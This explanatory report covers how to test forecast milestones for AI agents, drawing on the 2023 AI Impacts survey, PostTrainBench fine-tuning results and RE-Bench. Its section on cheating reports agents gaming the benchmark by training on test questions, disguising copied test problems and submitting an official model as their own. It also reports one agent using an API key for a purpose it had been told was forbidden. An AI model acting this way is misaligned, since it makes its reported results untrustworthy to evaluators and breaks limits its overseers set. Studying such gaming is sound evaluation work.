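# Testing forecast milestones for autonomous AI agents

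## What a milestone forecast says and what a test of it must settle

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal using tools such as a web browser or a command line. It chooses each action after seeing the result of the last, sometimes for hours. Researchers, forecasters and AI companies have named milestones, which are things that agents will one day do alone, such as fine-tuning a language model (training it further to improve it at something), building a website that takes payments, buying a product online or writing a publishable paper. A milestone forecast gives the date by which someone expects agents to reach a milestone, or the probability that they will reach it by a given date.

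Forecasts like these are of little use unless people can check them later. Checking a forecast requires operationalising its milestone, which means turning the sentence that describes it into a test whose result anyone can verify. Two people may agree on what an agent did and still disagree about whether it reached the milestone if the sentence doesn't specify how much help the agent could have, how much it could spend, or how often it had to succeed.

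### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

Several agent milestones come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. The invitations reached 18,459 working email addresses, and about 15% of recipients responded (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average. This is a small concern here because the questions depend on what the richest laboratories could do.

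The survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Each respondent was asked about four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. Respondents forecast when a task would become "feasible", not when an AI system would actually do it. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to.

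Five of the tasks describe work that an agent would do at a computer, and in all five the AI gets no further human input after the opening instructions. In short form they are:

| Milestone | What the AI starts with | What it must do | When the 2023 forecast reaches even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a model | A one-sentence description | Download an open-source language model and improve its score on a predetermined benchmark | By 2028 |
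| Build a payment site | A set of specifications | Build the visible pages, the server behind them and a secure payment connection, all from scratch | By 2028 |
| Find and patch a security flaw | A one-sentence description | Find and fix a flaw in an open-source project with more than 100,000 users | Within 10 years |
| Replicate a paper | A study from a leading machine-learning conference | Repeat the study to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge | In about 12 years |
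| Run a study and write the paper | A one-sentence research question | Do the research and write a paper good enough for a leading machine-learning conference | In about 19 years |

The two research milestones were among the few that respondents placed more than ten years away. The 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the number of such tasks as four in one sentence but then lists six. The peer-reviewed version (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives six.

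None of the five wordings specifies a price, a time limit or a success rate. The survey's separate question about machines outperforming people at everything did include cost, since the machines had to work "better and more cheaply" than human workers.

The definition of "feasible" also makes these milestones easier to confirm than to refute. A task is feasible if an agent on sale today does it, but it may still be feasible if every such agent fails, because a well-funded laboratory might be able to build a system for that one task within a year. Testing public agents therefore sets a stricter standard than the one the respondents forecast.

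The dates in the table come from a curve, and it helps to know how Grace and colleagues drew it. Half the respondents named the number of years until a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Either way each person supplied three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The researchers then fitted a gamma distribution to the three points. This is a family of curves that start at zero today, climb, and level off towards certainty:

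$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

Here $F(t)$ is the probability that the task is feasible within $t$ years, $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at 1, and $k$ (shape) and $\theta$ (scale) determine which curve in the family is used. For each person, the researchers chose the $k$ and $\theta$ that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the three stated probabilities. Then they averaged everyone's curves year by year. The forecast date is the year in which the averaged curve crosses 50%.

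An average of this sort can give a forecast that no respondent holds. For example, if half the respondents give a task a 90% chance by 2028 and the other half give it 10%, the averaged curve passes through 50% in 2028.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined these steps. A curve with two adjustable numbers can pass exactly through two points but generally not through three, and some of the fits were poor. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Such errors had little effect on the average of everyone's curves. Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean has a larger effect, giving later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones. Adamczewski has very little confidence that either method is better.

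The form of the question strongly affected the forecasts. Asked when machines would outperform humans at every task, respondents who filled in years put even odds 17 years away, while those who filled in probabilities put them 34 years away. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate and give the two equal weight. A date such as 2028 is thus the midpoint of a wide probability distribution, and it depends partly on how the survey phrased the question.

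### Agents, scaffolds and benchmarks

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs software that passes it the contents of the screen or file, carries out the actions it chooses, and keeps a memory of what has happened so far. This software is called a scaffold, or by some developers a harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the scaffold together. A failure may be caused by the scaffold, and a report that a model passed is incomplete unless it also names the scaffold.

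A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare agents. It gives a score on a scale, but a milestone is either met or not, so somebody has to decide what score counts as meeting it.

### The choices a tester has to make

Test designers need to settle at least eight things before a test of a milestone can start: which tasks the agent will attempt, what information it starts with, whether the environment is live or controlled, how much human help it gets, how much money and time it can use, how its work is scored, what score counts as a pass, and how often it must succeed.

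"Build a payment site" could mean a one-page shop that sells a single mug or a marketplace with refunds, taxes and several currencies. A tester has to choose a version, and that choice can decide the result. Anthropic offers a useful minimum standard for a good task, which is that two experts in the field would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. The company also recommends preparing a reference solution, a known answer that passes, to prove that the task is possible. When current models fail every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more often broken than too hard.

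A small omission in the starting information can make an agent fail a task. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line jobs, such as building an operating-system kernel from source code. An audit of it found tasks that require a script but don't specify where to save it, even though the automatic check looks in only one place, so an agent can write a perfect script and still fail. The survey's "one-sentence description" is likely to cause the same problem on a larger scale, because one sentence can hardly contain everything a grader will check.

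The next choice is between a live website that the public uses and a controlled environment, which is a copy that the tester can reset after each run. A copy makes runs comparable, and the tester can look inside it. WebArena, a benchmark of web browser tasks, checks the site's own records to see whether an order exists, rather than relying on the confirmation page. Live sites have obstacles that copies tend to leave out. When AI Digest, a group that runs public demonstrations of agents, gave four of them access to the open internet in 2025, some could not create accounts because they failed the picture puzzles that websites use to keep robots out, or because the site required a phone number. Whether such a puzzle belongs in the test depends on the milestone. It belongs in a test of "can buy a product online" but would get in the way of testing "understands how to fill in an order form."

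The same demonstration shows how hard a result can be to interpret when humans help. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. On 18 June, 23 people met in a San Francisco park for what AI Digest calls the first AI-organised event. The agents wrote the story and the slides, made the sign-up form and did the publicity, but they had no money and never booked a venue. On day 20 the staff told them to stop searching and pick a park. A visitor to their chat had explained how to reserve a library room online, the staff found someone to film the event, and a volunteer read out the slides. One could argue either way about whether AI organised this event. A tester can make the question easier to settle by separating the help that any client gives a human organiser, such as stating preferences and signing for payments,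 from help that rescues the agent from a mistake. If the tester also records every intervention, readers who draw the line elsewhere can redo the count.

An agent's budget changes what a test measures. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources, from a strict limit to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mostly prevented crashes, and scores changed no more than chance would explain. Beyond that, agents could install large software packages and use brute-force solutions that a tight limit rules out. Similarly, an agent with a thousand dollars of computing and a week to spend may pass a test that it would fail with ten dollars and an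 hour.

A scoring rule must be based on the actual outcome rather than the agent's report, because an agent may say it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. Automated code checks are cheap and consistent, but they can reject good work that the people who wrote them did not foresee. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Human graders and judge models (language models that mark an agent's work) handle unexpected solutions better, but they cost more or are less consistent. The tester must also choose between counting only finished tasks and giving partial credit, since an agent that completes 90% of every task would score 0% by the first method and 90% by the second.

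A test must also settle the pass mark. The survey's fine-tuning milestone sets a very low one, since any improvement on the chosen benchmark counts, even a tenth of a point. The pass mark for the paper-writing milestone is high but vague, because reviewers at the same conference may disagree about the same paper. A pass mark is most informative when it is set relative to a baseline, such as the score of a human professional given the same tasks and the same time.

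Last, a tester must say how often the agent has to succeed, because an agent that can do a task once may not do it reliably. If an agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, its chance of at least one success in three independent attempts is $1 - 0.25^3$, or 98%, but its chance of succeeding all three times is $0.75^3$, or 42%. A single success is a fair standard for a claim about what is possible, provided that the report also gives the number of failures, but it is the wrong standard for someone who wants to hand over the work and stop watching.

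### Why many steps are hard

Long tasks make reliability harder to reach, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a task has 30 steps, the agent gets each one right with probability 98%, the steps are independent of one another, and any mistake ruins the task. The chance of a clean run is then

$$0.98^{30} \approx 0.55$$

An agent that gets 98% of its steps right finishes a little over half of its 30-step runs. Small differences in accuracy change this result a lot. At 95% per step the agent finishes 21% of its runs, and at 99% it finishes 74%. To finish 90% of them, it would need to be right about 99.65% of the time, or make one mistake in roughly 285 steps. Longer runs also fail more often. With 98% accuracy, the agent finishes only 13% of 100-step runs.

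Real agents can notice an error and go back, so they do not quite behave this way. Suppose the agent writes the wrong date in an invitation at step 12, notices at step 15 and sends a correction. Whether step 12 ends up correct then depends on what the agent does later, so the steps are no longer independent, and a mistake no longer ends the run. If the agent repairs four out of five of its mistakes, only 0.4% of steps leave lasting damage, and the chance of a successful run rises to $0.996^{30}$, or about 89%, even though the agent's first-try accuracy has not changed.

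Dependence can also make things worse. In the AI Digest project, OpenAI's o3 model told the other agents about a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist. All four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Once this false belief was in the agents' notes, it spoiled a long series of later steps. Agents can also recover from errors. When someone pointed out that the sign-up form did not work, Claude Sonnet 3.7 fixed it. These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may recover more often.

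Multiplying step accuracies also assumes that mistakes are independent, which they may not be. If a task has 30 steps and the average accuracy is 98% per step, the share of runs without any mistake could be as low as 40%, if no run contains more than one mistake, or as high as 98%, if all the mistakes fall in the same 2% of runs. Independence gives only one figure in that range, so a tester has to run whole tasks to find out how often an agent completes them.

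### A worked example: a child's birthday party

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who publishes AI forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence, listed five things that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year, with about 80% confidence in each. One was to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. This includes finding a time that suits the guests of honour, writing the invitation, tracking replies, and ordering enough food and a cake, decorations and piñata that match the theme, while meeting constraints such as a budget and dietary restrictions. Cotra put organising a wedding for 100 guests, which involves finding a venue and dealing with caterers and photographers, on a list of harder things that she thought AI probably still would not be able to do.

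Cotra saw that the wording did not specify the cost of running the AI, and suggested in a footnote an amount comparable to what a person would charge for the same job. Where a direct test would be impractical, friends who know the current systems well would judge whether the milestone had been met.

In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scored the forecasts as of 13 August with the help of two AI models, Fable and Sol. The wedding was clearly still out of reach, but the models disagreed about the party. Fable's answer was that an agent had probably managed one already without public documentation, and Sol's was that probably none had. Cotra leaned towards Sol but settled on "unclear", since agents might manage a party if somebody put more work into the scaffold and spent more on running the model than a child's birthday is worth. The verdict on the party therefore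 depended on the scaffold and the budget, and the forecast had specified neither precisely.

The table below sets out one possible test. It is an illustration with invented numbers.

| Choice | Setting in the illustrative test |
|---|---|
| Tasks | Ten real parties for ten families, each with about 20 guests, a theme and at least one food allergy |
| Starting information | A one-page brief, a guest list with email addresses, and the parents' calendar |
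| Environment | Live: real shops, real guests, real email |
| Human help | Parents answer questions about taste and approve payments; they do not search, remind or correct |
| Money and time | $600 for each party, a separate $200 for running the agent, three weeks from brief to party |
| Scoring rule | A ten-item checklist, which two people mark independently from receipts, emails and what arrives at the door |
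| Pass mark | See below |
| How often | At least eight parties out of ten, with one scaffold for all of them |

The live setting is the natural choice for this milestone, because late replies and sold-out cakes are much of what makes organising a party hard. But it is expensive, and the tester cannot rerun a party that went wrong. The $200 follows Cotra's footnote, assuming a person would need eight hours at $25 an hour. The same scaffold must serve all ten families, so that nobody can hand-build a new system for each party.

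Suppose an agent organizes the ten parties. For six of them, it gets every item on the checklist right. For three, it gets one small thing wrong: the piñata arrives a day late, the balloons show the wrong cartoon character, or the guest count leaves out someone who replied at the last minute. At the remaining party, the food contains nuts and one child is allergic to them.

The same runs, scored on the same checklist, can pass or fail the test depending on the pass mark. One reasonable pass mark requires all ten items, because Cotra's description explicitly lists the theme and the replies, and a parent who still has to check everything has not saved much work. The agent met this mark at six parties, so it fails the test. Another reasonable pass mark requires nine of the ten items and no breach of the allergy or budget limits, because parents who are able to organise a party also forget items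 such as the piñata. The agent met this mark at nine parties, so it passes.

A human baseline would help the tester choose between the two marks. If the tester gives the same ten briefs to parents or professional planners before the agent starts, and they get everything right at only five parties, then the all-ten mark is above the ordinary human level and a poor interpretation of the milestone. Someone who only wants to know whether an AI has ever done this can stop testing after the first party with no mistakes. A parent might reject both marks because they wouldn't hire a planner who serves nuts to an allergic child once in ten parties.

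Ten parties is also a small sample. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 80% will miss the target of eight out of ten about a third of the time, and an agent with a true rate of 60% will reach it about one time in six. More parties would make both errors less likely, but each one needs a family, guests and $600. This is a strong practical argument for simulating the shops and guests, even where the live version is the more faithful test.

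The clear one-page brief also makes the job easier. Cotra notes that the forecast's milestones were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them disproportionately easy for AI systems. Many real parties begin with a vague request, such as a parent asking whether someone could sort out Saturday. A test that began with such a request would be harder to pass, and two markers would find it harder to agree on the result.

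## Fine-tuning a language model without human help

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test of the survey's fine-tuning milestone, which requires only some improvement on a benchmark chosen beforehand. It gave agents small language models, one processor and ten hours, and measured how much the models improved.

The benchmark is named after post-training, a stage in building a language model. A company first trains the model to continue text, using a vast amount of writing. The resulting base model has absorbed a lot of knowledge but makes a poor assistant, because it hasn't been trained to answer requests. Post-training then turns it into something people can use, most commonly by fine-tuning it on examples of requests paired with good answers.

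### How PostTrainBench works

Each run begins with one base model and one target benchmark. The four base models are Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts, and all four models are very small by current standards. The seven benchmarks cover mathematics, science, programming, medical advice, creative writing and function calling, which means turning a request into a correctly formed software command. Pairing every model with every benchmark gives 28 tasks. Rank and colleagues ran the leading agents on all 28 tasks three times and most other agents once.

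The agent works on a machine with a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor that rents for about $3 an hour. It has unrestricted internet access and a script that scores a model on the target benchmark. It gets no starter code, training data or suggested settings, so it has to find or write the data, choose a training method, and write and debug the program. When the ten hours run out, or the agent decides it has finished, Rank and colleagues score the model it has left in a particular folder.

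The agent may not train on the benchmark's questions or answers, alter the scoring script, or fine-tune or submit any model other than the one it was given. It may look at the test questions and run the test any number of times. This is a little generous, because an agent that trains several versions and keeps the one with the best test score benefits from luck as well as skill.

A judge agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex enforces the rules. It reads the code from each run and decides separately whether test data got into the training and whether the tested agent used a forbidden model. If it finds either violation, the run receives the untouched base model's score.

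The survey's AI starts with a one-sentence description, while PostTrainBench's instructions fill most of a page. The first sentence of those instructions names the model and the benchmark and states the aim. Most of the rest is rules and facts about the machine, with no advice on how to train a model. The main help is the working scoring script and the installed software. Under a strict reading of the survey, the agent would have to set these up itself, but that looks like less work than the debugging agents already do in these runs.

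### One run from start to finish

Rank and colleagues published an outline of a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The agent listed seven tasks for itself, checked the clock and the processor, and tested the base model on 20 problems, but the model solved none.

The agent then searched the web for a collection of programming exercises and wrote a training script. To keep test problems out of the training data, the script removed any exercise containing one of more than 70 function names from HumanEval. The agent first tried to train on 203,178 examples, going through them twice, but the run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was 38% done. With just under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and went through them once, and this run finished.

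The new model would not load because a configuration file was missing. The agent identified and downloaded the file, and the model then scored 28.7% on 150 problems. The agent used most of the remaining time to train again on 30,000 examples, and the score rose to 37.3%. The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes. Opus 4.5 cost $4.62, and the processor cost somewhat under $30 at the rental price above.

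This run fairly clearly meets the survey's wording. The agent recovered from a bad decision that would otherwise have left it with nothing after the first six hours, although someone experienced in fine-tuning would probably have estimated the training time before starting.

### How seven scores become one

PostTrainBench first averages an agent's results on each benchmark over the four base models. It then combines the seven averages into one score, giving each benchmark a weight:

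$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \hat{w}_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{base}}$ is the base models' average score on benchmark $i$, and $s_i^{\text{instruct}}$ is the average score of the official versions, which are the same four models after their developers' own post-training. The second formula scales the weights so they add up to 1. A benchmark gets a large weight if official post-training raised its score only a little. Official post-training raised the average score by 27.5 points on AIME 2025 and 83.5 on function calling, so a point on AIME counts about three times as much as a point on function calling.

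These are the weights and scores, in per cent, for the base models, the best agent in the paper (Claude Opus 4.6 with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold) and the official models. "Few-shot" means the prompt contains some worked examples.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Base | Base, few-shot | Opus 4.6 | Official |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 0.2265 | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 29.2 |
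| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 0.2246 | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| HealthBench-Easy | Medical conversations | 0.1841 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 18.8 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 0.1061 | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems | 0.0936 | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 87.0 |
| ArenaHard-Writing | Creative writing | 0.0904 | 1.3 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 70.2 |
| BFCL | Function calling | 0.0746 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 85.0 |

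Multiplying Opus 4.6's scores by the weights, in the order of the table, gives

$$1.13 + 5.73 + 3.46 + 2.62 + 3.84 + 0.71 + 5.66 \approx 23.1$$

The published figure is 23.2%, and rounding accounts for the difference.

The weighting has a simple meaning that the formula hides. A benchmark's weight is one divided by the gap between the base and official scores, so multiplying the weight by the agent's gain gives the share of that gap that the agent closed. If $g_i$ is this share, the overall score is

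$$S = 7.5 + 43.6 \times \frac{1}{7}\sum_{i=1}^{7} g_i$$

where 7.5 is the base models' overall score and 43.6 is the distance from there to the official models' 51.1. Every benchmark therefore counts equally, once its gain is measured as a share of what official post-training achieved. Opus 4.6 closed 89% of the gap on function calling, 61% on GPQA, 31% on GSM8K, 28% on HealthBench-Easy, 20% on HumanEval, 12% on AIME and 9% on creative writing. The average is 36%.

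The GPQA share is less impressive than it looks. The questions are multiple choice, and random guessing would score 25%. The base models score only 8.5% because they often fail to answer in the format the scoring script requires. A model that learned only to reply with a random letter in the right format would close 60% of the gap, almost exactly the share Opus 4.6 achieved.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the combined score as a measure of broad post-training competence rather than performance on any one model or task. The breakdown by task only partly supports this. Function calling and GPQA account for about 9.4 of the 15.6 points that Opus 4.6 added to the base score, and the models it fine-tuned did no better than chance on GPQA.

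### Which bar an agent has to clear

Whether agents can fine-tune a language model depends heavily on what their score is compared with.

| Score | Overall | How the models got it |
|---|---|---|
| Base, zero-shot | 7.5% | No training; the question alone |
| Base, few-shot | 18.1% | No training; worked examples in the prompt |
| Best agent in the paper | 23.2% | Up to ten hours of training by Opus 4.6 |
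| Official models | 51.1% | The developers' own post-training |

The survey's wording requires only an improvement, so the natural score to beat is the zero-shot base score. Rank and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and scaffold, and 19 beat it. Opus 4.6 did so on all seven benchmarks, and its overall score varied little across three passes (standard deviation 1.8 points). Cheating cannot explain the result either, since Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.6% and the judge found no forbidden data in any of its runs. The Opus and Gemini entries both date from February 2026, about two years before the survey's even-odds date.

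The few-shot baseline is harder to beat. Rank and colleagues gave the base models some worked examples and dropped the chat format that had confused them, which raised the overall score from 7.5% to 18.1% without any further training. No agent beats this baseline consistently. The models Opus 4.6 trained score 5 points higher overall, but the whole lead comes from function calling, where worked examples hardly helped the base models. On the other six benchmarks combined, the trained models did slightly worse than the base models with examples.

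One can object that the few-shot bar is the wrong one, since post-training is meant to make a model behave well without examples in its prompt, and an agent that achieves this has done something useful. But the comparison helps to separate two possible reasons for a rising score. The agent may have taught the model something, or it may have brought out an existing ability by training the model to answer in the right form. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach the 30% range fairly easily through format and instruction-following alone. The distinction hardly matters for the survey's milestone, because Opus 4.6 beats both bars by more than 70 points on function calling.

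No agent in the paper comes near the official models overall. Clark, in *ImportAI 449*, a newsletter about AI research, concludes from the gap that humans are still much better at this work. That is probably right, but the official models are an imperfect comparison. The agents look worse than they are because the developers' teams had far more computing power, often thousands of processor-hours against the agent's ten. But the agents also had an easier task. The developers had to produce one model that could chat, write code, reason, use several languages and refuse dangerous requests, while an agent is allowed to produce a different model for each benchmark and let it forget everything else.

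This second advantage probably explains the few cases in which agents won. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. On the same benchmark, an agent brought SmolLM3-3B to 91%, against 84% for Hugging Face's own version, even though Hugging Face had trained it to use tools. The third win is Gemma-3-4B on GPQA, by 33% to 31%. This is weak evidence that the agent did better than Google, although Rank and colleagues call the gain substantial. GPQA has 448 questions, so chance alone moves a score near 33% by about two points in either direction, and the agent's score is the best from many runs.

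The function-calling wins are too large to be due to chance. They show that an agent can, within a day, beat a professional team's general-purpose model on a narrow, automatically checked skill. This is well above what the survey required, but it is not evidence that an agent could have built the general-purpose model.

### How agents cheated

The 89% also needs scrutiny because the agent that achieved it, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, repeatedly trained on the benchmark's answers, more often than any other agent. The function-calling benchmark is available online in a file labelled "train" that actually contains the test questions. Over 12 function-calling runs, Rank and colleagues found violations with three of the four base models. A flagged run gets the base score, so the 89% must come from a run in which the judge found no violation. The most striking win in the paper is therefore only as trustworthy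 as the judge. Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge can both miss violations and see them where there are none.

The misleading file name makes that case look partly like an honest mistake, but other cases do not. MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model, loaded all 448 GPQA questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit, or memorise the test. Opus 4.6 copied HumanEval problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names, but left the logic and test cases unchanged. Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, failed several times to train Qwen3-1.7B, then handed in the official version instead and wrote a note in the script saying so.

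Some cases are harder to classify as cheating or not. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had got wrong and wrote new training examples to target those failures. Kimi K2.5 read HealthBench's marking criteria and generated conversations to match them. Both resemble teaching to the test, and people would disagree about whether that is cheating. Opus 4.6 also trained on a public collection of programming exercises that includes problems derived from HumanEval. An honest engineer could do the same without noticing the overlap.

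One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, broke a rule it had earlier acknowledged. Some benchmarks use an OpenAI model to mark answers, so the agent has a key to OpenAI's paid service, with an instruction in the script to use it only for marking. About two and a half hours into a run, the agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with the key. Around hour seven, after several failed training attempts, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in the agent's working memory by then. If so, the fault lies as much in the scaffold's memory as in the model, and repeating the rule at intervals might prevent such violations.

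In a later round of checks on newly added agents, the judge raised 23 flags against five of them. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of these, in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. Their own results leave that uncertain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came second overall, had no flags, while the much weaker MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5 had several. Differences in how the companies trained their models would explain the pattern about as well.

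The penalties also affect what the scores mean. Opus 4.6 received eight flags in its 12 HumanEval runs, so up to two thirds of those runs may have received the base score. Its 24.7% on HumanEval therefore reflects both how well it trains models and how often the judge caught it breaking the rules. If it had followed the rules, it might have scored higher or lower on that benchmark.

Thinking Aides, a reading group that discussed the paper, blamed the benchmark. *To Train or To Game* argues that the easiest way to raise a score in PostTrainBench is often illegitimate, that the penalty comes only afterward, and that to the agent, improving the model and gaming the test differ only in which gives the higher score. The first two points are fair. The third is hard to reconcile with the runs. The instructions made the distinction clear, and although agents sometimes ignored it, they regularly noted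 the rules and took trouble to obey them, as Opus 4.5 did with its list of 70 function names.

### Time, scaffold and method

Most agents did not use their full ten hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three. In tests with shorter limits, agents averaged 10% to 12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving at about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Rank and colleagues also tried a 20-hour limit but dropped it because agents often stopped well before ten hours.

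Some later entries on the *PostTrainBench* website are marked "reprompted", meaning that a person told the agent to continue whenever it stopped early. This is a mild form of human help, since the message contains no information about the task and a few lines of code in the scaffold could send it automatically. But an agent that needs this message does not manage its own time, which is part of working alone. The website lists these entries separately from the ordinary ones, so readers can decide whether to count them.

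Whether an agent passes can depend on the scaffold. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold but 7.7% with OpenCode, an open-source one. The lower score is barely above that of the untouched base models, so a test with OpenCode alone would have suggested that the agent could hardly fine-tune a model. The same switch lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by about three points and did not lower Opus 4.5's. The OpenCode figures come from single passes, so the small differences mean little, but the 12-point drop is far larger than the variation between passes.

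Letting a model reason for longer had mixed effects. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 13.8% at the medium reasoning setting and 17.8% at high, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max did best at medium. At high, GPT-5.1 Codex Max produced almost twice as much text as at medium, so the scaffold had to compress its memory more often. Rank and colleagues believe this lowered its score.

All the agents relied on supervised fine-tuning, a well-known method in which the model learns to imitate example answers. They applied it competently and put their effort into better data and settings, sometimes writing ten versions of the same script. Only Claude models also used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and is trained to favor the correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a stage of reinforcement learning in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%, yet Opus 4.6 scored higher, so the more advanced method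 did not by itself produce a better model. Rank and colleagues expect that catching up with the official models will take reinforcement learning, training on the outputs of stronger models, or new methods.

### Scores since the paper

The top score rose from 9.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, to 23.2% with Opus 4.6 roughly six months later. At that rate, agents would match the official models' 51.1% in early 2027. There is good reason to expect slower progress, because the early points come largely from fixing the format of answers, while the later ones require the model to get better at mathematics or writing. Better scaffolds and longer working sessions could speed up progress.

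According to the website's list of changes, Claude Opus 4.7 took first place on 24 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 joined the table five days later. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists figures from the end of May in *General Reasoning Average on PostTrainBench*. Opus 4.6 with a larger working memory scores 28.5% there, and Opus 4.7 scores 25.3%. These figures are only a rough guide to the official table because Wizwand uses a different average from Rank and colleagues. It lists the official models at 44.8%, compared with 51.1% in the official table.

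The highest agent score on Wizwand's list is 31.9%, achieved by GLM-4.7, an open Chinese model, with a method called ANDES that its developers tested on PostTrainBench. With their scaffold alone, GLM-4.7 scores about 20%. In the original paper, where it ran on OpenCode, it scored 7.5%, which was no improvement on the base models. The averages were calculated differently, but the gain is still large given that the model was no bigger. This suggests that a system built for the purpose can get much more from a modest model than a general scaffold can. The result is relevant to the survey because its definition of "feasible" covers systems built for a single task.

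None of these systems had caught up with the official models by the end of May. Those results are weak evidence about the rest of 2026, because companies have released several stronger models since. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, came out four months later. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for real-world coding, among other things.

### RE-Bench and the comparison with human experts

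A human engineer with the same ten hours and single H100 would be a fairer comparison than the official models, but Rank and colleagues did not test one. An older benchmark, RE-Bench, made this kind of comparison. Wijk, Lin and colleagues published it in 2024 for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

RE-Bench consists of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. One is to fine-tune GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, so that it answers questions well, with a judge model comparing the answers. Another is to make a fine-tuning program run faster without changing its result. Every problem comes with a starting solution that works badly and a scoring rule that the participant can see. Wijk and colleagues also prepared a strong reference solution for each, and they report results on a common scale:

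$$\text{score} = \frac{s - s_{\text{start}}}{s_{\text{reference}} - s_{\text{start}}}$$

A participant who improves nothing scores 0, and one who equals the reference solution scores 1. Scores above 1 are possible. Like PostTrainBench's weights, this score measures a share of the gap, but its upper end is a solution to the same problem rather than a product that a company built for wider purposes.

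Wijk and colleagues had 61 human experts make 71 eight-hour attempts. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The problems were therefore hard for professionals but possible within a working day, which is useful context for interpreting an agent's failure.

Whether the agents or the experts scored higher depended on the time allowed. With two hours in total for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents. The agents produced and tested ideas more than ten times as fast as people, so they made most of their gains early, while the experts kept finding improvements. These were models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what agents can do now,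 but any claim that an agent fine-tunes models "as well as an expert" is still incomplete without the number of hours.

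## Building a website that takes payments

The payment-site milestone in the survey by Grace and colleagues tests a wider range of abilities than the fine-tuning milestone. The finished site has to work for its visitors, handle payments correctly and keep attackers out. An agent can do well at one of these and badly at another, and each has its own benchmarks.

### Whole websites from a page of text

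The closest test of building a working site is Vibe Code Bench, run by the testing company Vals AI. It is named after "vibe coding", which means describing software in plain language and having an AI write the code. *Vibe Code Bench* (Tran, Nashold and colleagues, 2026) contains specifications for 100 web applications, such as a habit tracker, a service for reserving parking spaces and a tool for approving purchases. Each specification is less than a page long. Half of the applications are public, and the other half form the test set used for the official scores.

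The agent works alone for up to five hours or, in the current version, 1,000 turns. It has a command line, a browser, a database service that also handles logins, and an account with the payments company Stripe in test mode, where made-up card numbers work and no money moves. When it finishes, a second agent opens the site in a browser and follows written workflows, such as signing up, publishing a post and commenting on it. Each application has between 6 and 23 workflows, and its score is the share that pass. The testing agent sees only what a visitor would see, so the first agent can write the code in any way.

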